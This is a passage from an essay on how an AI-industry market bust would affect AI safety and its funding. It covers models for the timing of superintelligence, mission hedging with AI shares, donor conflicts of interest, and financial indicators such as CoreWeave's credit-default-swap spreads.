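The argument depends on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people alive now, and he warns at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that other important factors would affect the best timing. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who is 58, is one of the people whose interests Bostrom counts, but he calls the paper's position abhorrent in present circumstances and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom also accepts that the best delay could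 be far longer if medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence, though one reader complained that he never estimates how likely that is.

Jones is more cautious, although he is an economist who studies growth. In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a yearly risk of extinction. It is worth continuing as long as

risk per year × value of a year of life < growth per year

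with the value of a year of life measured in years of average consumption. For an average American he puts a year of life at $250,000 and consumption at $40,000 a year, so the value is about 6. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, the left side is 6 per cent and AI is worth using. At 2 per cent it is 12 per cent, and people should stop at once.

In Jones's model, how long people should keep using AI depends on how much extra money benefits those who are already well off. If it still benefits them a fair amount, people should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. Under a slightly less generous assumption, which economists also often use, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent. The difference is so large because additional wealth becomes less and less useful, while extinction would take away everything people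 already have. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up", so the model is better for finding out what matters than for deciding what to do.

Under the same rule, a risk above 0.17 per cent a year would be too high if AI added only one percentage point a year to growth. Jones makes an exception for AI that extends lives, because people don't tire of staying alive as quickly as they tire of extra money. He and Bostrom therefore disagree less than it seems. Both would accept a lot of risk for longer lives, and Jones would accept much less for higher incomes.

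In these models, a year's delay always loses a year of benefits. It makes people safer in the long run only if someone uses the time to reduce the risk. Otherwise, the same dangerous system arrives a year later. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include safety progress during a pause. An August 2025 correction showed that a coding error had hidden some cases in which a pause was the best choice. A bust might leave safety researchers with less money, so a year's delay from a bust may be worth less than a planned pause of the same length.

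### Future people and poor people

People who give equal weight to future generations usually care much less about delay. Extinction would prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing, so a small reduction in its probability can outweigh what people alive today would lose by waiting. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work reached this conclusion, and that on this view even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. The same reasoning would make a bust look much worse if it increased that risk, for example because developers cut corners.

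Not everyone accepts that people who may never exist have a claim on people who do. A worker who loses her job in 2027 is certainly harmed, whereas the people who would benefit from a slightly safer twenty-third century are hypothetical. Someone who rejects the claims of future people can still care about extinction, because it would kill everyone alive at the time, but the size of the risk then matters even more.

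In Jones's model, poorer people have more reason to gamble on growth, because extra income does them more good. On the less generous of his two assumptions, the value of a year of life is 6 for somebody with average American consumption, 2.5 for somebody with half that and 13 for somebody with double. With growth of 10 per cent a year, the poorest of the three should accept an extinction risk of up to 4 per cent a year, and the richest only 0.8 per cent. This assumes that everybody gets the same percentage gain from AI, which is far from certain. Still, wealthy people who hope a bust will slow AI down have reason to ask whether others would make the same choice.

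The same assumption makes losses to poor people count for more. A dollar matters four times as much to someone with half the average consumption as to someone with average consumption, and sixteen times as much as to someone with twice the average. If people with half the average bore the whole $1.5 trillion loss, the break-even reduction in risk would rise from 0.03 to 0.14 points. If people with twice the average bore it, it would fall to about 0.01. A crash that mainly hurt wealthy shareholders would therefore be much easier to justify than one that caused mass unemployment, even if both cost the same amount.

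In The National Memo's *Bursting The AI Bubble Just Might Be Better For (Almost) Everyone*, Dean Baker says he thinks a crash could help ordinary workers. He reasons that too little spending in the economy causes unemployment and too much causes inflation. He cites a Moody's analysis which found that the richest fifth of Americans accounted for all the growth in real spending over a year. If a crash made them spend less, he argues, the government could help workers spend more without causing inflation.

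Workers would lose first. Baker himself points out that the jobs lost in the dot-com crash took four years to come back. Any gain to workers depends on Congress acting, so it should be weighted by the chance that Congress does, while the job losses count in full. If that chance is one in four, the benefits would have to be at least four times as large as the harm to offset it.

### Errors of judgement

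Many people have a reason to want one answer. People who dislike AI companies may welcome a crash because it would punish those companies, without asking who else would suffer. They may find it helpful to imagine a crash that leaves Google with its rivals' data centres and best researchers. If that crash appeals to them less, they probably wanted a crash partly to see particular companies fail.

Owners of AI shares have the opposite problem. They may dismiss talk of a bust as ignorance, or insist that a crash would ruin everyone when most of the harm would fall on them. They can ask what they would think if they had sold all their AI shares in September. People who don't see themselves as investors can have the same problem. A safety researcher whose salary comes from Anthropic shareholders has a personal reason to believe that a bust would be terrible for safety. The belief may still be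 correct, so the right response is to check the evidence for it more carefully.

People's hopes can also affect how likely they think a bust is. Remmelt Ellen, whose campaign against AI companies would have benefited from a crash, bet on one and soon halved his estimate of his chance of winning. It is safer to write down the probability of a bust before considering whether it would be good.

A small bust could have different effects from a large one, not just weaker ones. A fall in share prices alone can hurt safety groups without slowing AI, so someone who wants AI to slow down may find a mild bust worse than either a deep one or none at all.

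What happens after a bust is also a poor guide to whether the bust did good. If no AI catastrophe follows, those who wanted the bust will say that it worked. But in the invented example, where the bust did nothing, more than 96 per cent of busts and nearly 92 per cent of booms ended without a catastrophe.

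## Preparing for a bust without knowing its effect

A charity that funds AI safety research has to set its 2027 budget before anyone knows whether a bust is coming, or whether one would make its work more or less urgent. It can still separate precautions worth taking in every scenario from bets that would help in one and hurt in another. One test is how much people would regret a step if the boom resumed. Saving some money would cause a little regret, but spending two years preparing for a crash might cause a lot.

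### Precautions for every scenario

If a group's grants halve for two years, it loses one year's income in total, so a reserve of twelve months' spending would let it keep its whole team. The reserve should be in cash or short-term government bonds rather than a pledge of Anthropic shares, which would lose value just when grants were falling. But money held in reserve funds no research, so somebody who expects dangerous AI within a year or two may reasonably prefer to spend it.

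Donors can help by working out now what they can promise for two years, as Lewars (2026) recommends in *Most donors get risk wrong*. Lewars warns that one cheque with no follow-up is often worse than none. A forum commenter recalled that many people had left their jobs to start safety groups before FTX collapsed, so more people than before were competing for the remaining funding. A donor who has pledged $1 million a year from AI shares could avoid leaving grantees short in the same way by selling $2 million worth as soon as possible to cover both years.

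Safety advocates can check whether their arguments would still be credible after a crash. After two years of slow progress, a flat prediction that superintelligence will arrive by 2028 would look foolish, but an estimate of a 20 per cent chance would not.

Legislators need bills ready because the chance to pass them may be brief. The House of Representatives passed its version of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in April 2002, and a Senate committee approved another on 18 June, a week before WorldCom admitted its fraud, so Congress had a text to vote on when the scandal broke. For AI, one bill could require companies to disclose their guarantees and leases. Another could settle who guards a bankrupt developer's models and whether a buyer inherits its safety commitments. This second bill would also be useful if a single developer failed during a boom.

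### Bets on one scenario

*We're not prepared for an AI market crash* calls preparing for a crash "our best bet" and proposes funding a new movement outside AI safety. The money would be well spent if a crash weakened AI companies and angered the public, but much of it would be wasted if the boom resumed. A safety group that hires staff because it expects donations from Anthropic's employees is betting that the boom will continue.

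People can often plan for a bust instead of betting on its effect. A research group that hopes for cheap computing power after a crash can list the experiments it would run and the rent at which it could afford them, then wait instead of buying chips now. Campaigners can find out which organisations would join them before hiring anybody.

### Mission hedging

Investments are harder to postpone, because donors have to keep their money somewhere. Mission hedging means investing to have the most money in the situations where donations do the most good. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2015), the economist Brigitte Roth Tran suggested that a foundation might do better to buy more shares in a company whose business it opposes. The usual approaches were to sell the shares or ignore the issue.

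Her example is a charity that fights lung cancer and owns tobacco shares. If smoking increases, the shares probably rise, so the charity has more money when more people need help and less when fewer do. Holding the shares works best if each dollar does more good when the problem is bigger. An advertising campaign that persuades a fixed fraction of smokers to quit, for instance, helps more people when there are more smokers.

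Roth Tran (2017), a Federal Reserve working paper, expresses the trade-off mathematically. If a foundation moves a little money from share k to share j, the good it can expect to do changes in proportion to

E[M] × E[r_j − r_k] + (β_j − β_k) × Cov(M, r_m − r_f) + Cov(M, ε_j − ε_k)

Here M is the good that one more dollar would do, r_j and r_k are the shares' returns, and r_m − r_f is the market's return above the safe interest rate. β measures how strongly a share moves with the market, and ε is the part of its return that is specific to the company. The first term is the difference in expected returns. If money does more good when markets are up, the second term favours shares that follow the market. The third term is the mission hedge. Ordinary investors diversify to remove company-specific risk, but a foundation may want that risk if it brings in money when money is most useful.

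The full model adds three possible drawbacks: the foundation's own donors may object and give less, its purchases may help the company grow, and its managers may hate owning the shares. Roth Tran found that 64 per cent of American private foundations received no donations in 2011, so the first drawback often doesn't apply. She also doubted that most foundations were big enough to affect the companies, but concluded that each case needs its own assessment. In an interview with the American Economic Association, she called mission hedging "a specific strategy for specific foundations". The journal version, Roth Tran (2019), keeps the main result.

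### An example with $100 million

Suppose a donor has $100 million to invest now and give away later. AI shares are equally likely to double or to fall to 40% of their value, while an index fund will grow by 20% in either case. Both investments therefore have an expected value of $120 million.

If a dollar does three units of good in a boom and one in a bust, AI shares score (200 × 3 + 40 × 1) / 2 = 320. If it does one unit in a boom and three in a bust, they score (200 × 1 + 40 × 3) / 2 = 160.

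| | AI shares | Index fund |
|---|---|---|
| A dollar does three times as much good in a boom | 320 | 240 |
| A dollar does three times as much good in a bust | 160 | 240 |

Two donors who agree about share prices should therefore choose opposite portfolios if they disagree about when money is most useful. *When to diversify?* gives a formula that explains the gap:

expected good = expected money × expected good per dollar + their covariance

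The first part is 120 × 2 = 240 in every case. The covariance is +80 for AI shares if money does more good in a boom and −80 if money does more good in a bust. The covariance is zero for the index fund.

A donor who can't decide between the two beliefs gains little from acting on one of them. If she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that money is more useful in a boom, AI shares score 256, only 7 per cent more than the index fund.

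The example also assumes that the two-hundredth million does as much good as the first. Suppose instead that good grows with the square root of the money, so that four times the money does only twice the good. AI shares then do 11 per cent more good than the index fund if money is more useful in a boom, and 24 per cent less if it is more useful in a bust. The donor would need to be about 68 per cent confident that money is more useful in a boom before choosing AI shares. Very large donors should be especially cautious, because they have the most trouble finding good uses for extra money.

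### When a dollar does the most good

The case for donating during a boom is that AI advances faster then, so safety work is more urgent. Lewars argues that a donated dollar is worth the most when AI valuations crash, because most of the effective altruism movement's funding would fall at once and other donors would run out of money. He runs a charitable fund, so he has an interest in donors being able to keep giving, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

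*Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* makes the related point that donors may lose their AI wealth in the same scenarios where advanced AI goes badly. It also mentions the counterargument that AI shares are most likely to fall if AI proves less powerful than people expected.

These views conflict less once the kind of bust is clear. If shares fall while developers keep training bigger models, the danger is unchanged and donors are poorer, so a dollar for safety work does more good during the bust. If the technology disappoints, safety work can probably wait, so a dollar spent on it during the bust does less good.

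### How well AI shares track AI progress

A hedge also fails if share prices don't track AI progress. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, which uses data up to early 2022, found a correlation of only 0.17 between semiconductor shares and scores on AI tests. The correlation for the S&P 500 was 0.15, so chip shares were hardly a better hedge than the whole market. It gave a 70 per cent chance that safety donors should not move more money into such a hedge.

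Those data are now mainly of historical interest, because AI was then a small part of Google's business and no leading AI developer had publicly traded shares that depended almost entirely on AI. The correlation is probably higher today, but it is still far from perfect, since shares fell sharply this autumn while model releases continued.

The essay's preferred alternative was a diversified portfolio, bought partly with borrowed money because that gave a better return for the same risk. Borrowing is dangerous if a bust is likely, since lenders may force the donor to sell near the bottom. A diversified portfolio without the loan avoids this problem.

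*When to diversify?* suggests that a donor who cares only about AI risk might put about 20 per cent of their portfolio in AI shares. But it recommends that most effective altruists avoid whatever the movement's other donors already own. That advice is more relevant now that so much of the money expected for safety work is in Anthropic shares.

### The conflict of interest

Critics compare safety donors who own AI shares with climate donors who own oil companies. The safety donors' wealth could influence which groups they support and tempt them to put off selling for another year. Similarly, Roth Tran writes in a footnote that staff may fight a company less hard if its shares pay their salaries.

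Donors can avoid getting richer personally by moving the shares into a foundation or a donor-advised fund, an account whose money can go only to charity. But they may also want to be the person who gives away a billion dollars, and a charitable account doesn't remove that motive. Roth Tran suggests that a foundation worried about its reputation could use share options, or buy other companies whose fortunes rise and fall with the same harm. This would help with public relations, but the foundation would still gain when the harmful business grew.

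Another reply is that selling AI shares gives up too much potential gain. In a 2024 discussion, a defender of AI shares supposed that AI companies would grow from 5 per cent of the index to more than half if AI transformed the economy. A donor who owned only the index would then miss over 90 per cent of the gains, just when the money mattered most. This argument is weaker now because an index fund is already a substantial bet on AI. Nvidia alone was worth roughly 7 per cent of the American stock market in October 2026.

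One of Anthropic's early investors has argued that the company's founders would have raised the money anyway, and that the profits pay for more safety work when AI advances quickly. The investor also conceded that investing can look like approval and that private shares are hard to sell, so the money may come too late if dangerous AI arrives soon.

Donors can reduce the conflict of interest without selling all their AI shares. They can publish what they own, set a schedule for selling, and let people with no AI shares choose any grants that affect AI companies. The biggest donors have the strongest reason to sell, because they have the most influence over the field and, with diminishing returns, the least to gain from keeping the shares as a hedge.

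### Indicators to watch

No single figure shows which kind of bust is under way, but several together can narrow it down.

| Indicator | What it helps to distinguish | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' spending forecasts | A fall in share prices from a fall in investment | Quarterly results and calls with analysts |
| Cost of insuring neoclouds' debt | A credit squeeze from a fall in share prices alone | Data firms such as ICE Data Services, usually through the financial press |
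| Chip rents | Weak demand from a shortage of funding | Cloud companies' price lists and commercial price indexes |
| Developers' revenue | Trouble at one developer from an industry-wide stall | Anthropic's quarterly filings; press leaks for OpenAI |
| Safety staffing | Developers that protect safety work from those that cut it | No regular source; job adverts and announced departures give hints |
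| Progress of bills | A political opening from a retreat | Public records of Congress and state legislatures |

The price of debt insurance moves fastest but is easy to misread. The yearly cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt for five years passed 1,140 basis points on 15 October before falling to about 1,038, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave CDS spreads exceeded 1,000 bps*. ABC Money's *CoreWeave Credit Default Swaps Hit Record 1,038bp* (2026) also gives a peak of 1,194.5 from another data firm. The figures differ because dealers trade these contracts privately rather than on an exchange, so it is best to follow one firm's figures over time.

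The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?* reported that the price implied a 60 per cent chance of default. A rough formula for the chance of default within five years is

1 − e^(−5s / (1 − R))

where s is the yearly cost of insurance and R is the share of their money that lenders recover. At the peak of 1,194.5 basis points (11.945 per cent) and the customary recovery rate of 40 per cent, the chance is 63 per cent. If lenders recover only 20 per cent, the same price implies 53 per cent. As with option prices, both figures probably overstate the risk.

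Insurance can become expensive even when customers still want AI. CoreWeave's revenue more than doubled in the year to the second quarter. Gavan Nolan of S&P Global Market Intelligence told CNBC that demand for its services was not in doubt, and pointed instead to how much more cash it was spending than it earned. If insurance costs rise while chip rents hold up, lenders are probably withdrawing from a business that still has customers, but if rents collapse too, weak demand is probably the problem.

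Oracle's debt shows whether the squeeze is spreading beyond the neoclouds. *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that investors were insuring it against default too. UA.News put the cost at 282 basis points, far below CoreWeave's. But a cut in Oracle's credit rating could force some funds to sell its bonds, because their rules allow only safer debt.

Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue will be the best test of whether OpenAI's stall was specific to OpenAI. The Daily Upside put Anthropic's third-quarter growth at 45 per cent, and the same growth in the fourth quarter would bring revenue to about $24 billion. Revenue well above that would suggest that customers had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, while revenue close to the third quarter's $17 billion would suggest that the whole industry had stalled.

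Safety staffing is the hardest indicator to follow because nobody has a reliable starting figure. Developers could publish how many safety researchers they employ now, so that outsiders would notice a later cut.

It helps to decide in advance how to respond to each signal. For example, a safety group might commit this month to stop hiring if two of the four largest hyperscalers forecast lower spending for 2027 than for 2026, and to resume once its donors have confirmed their grants in writing.
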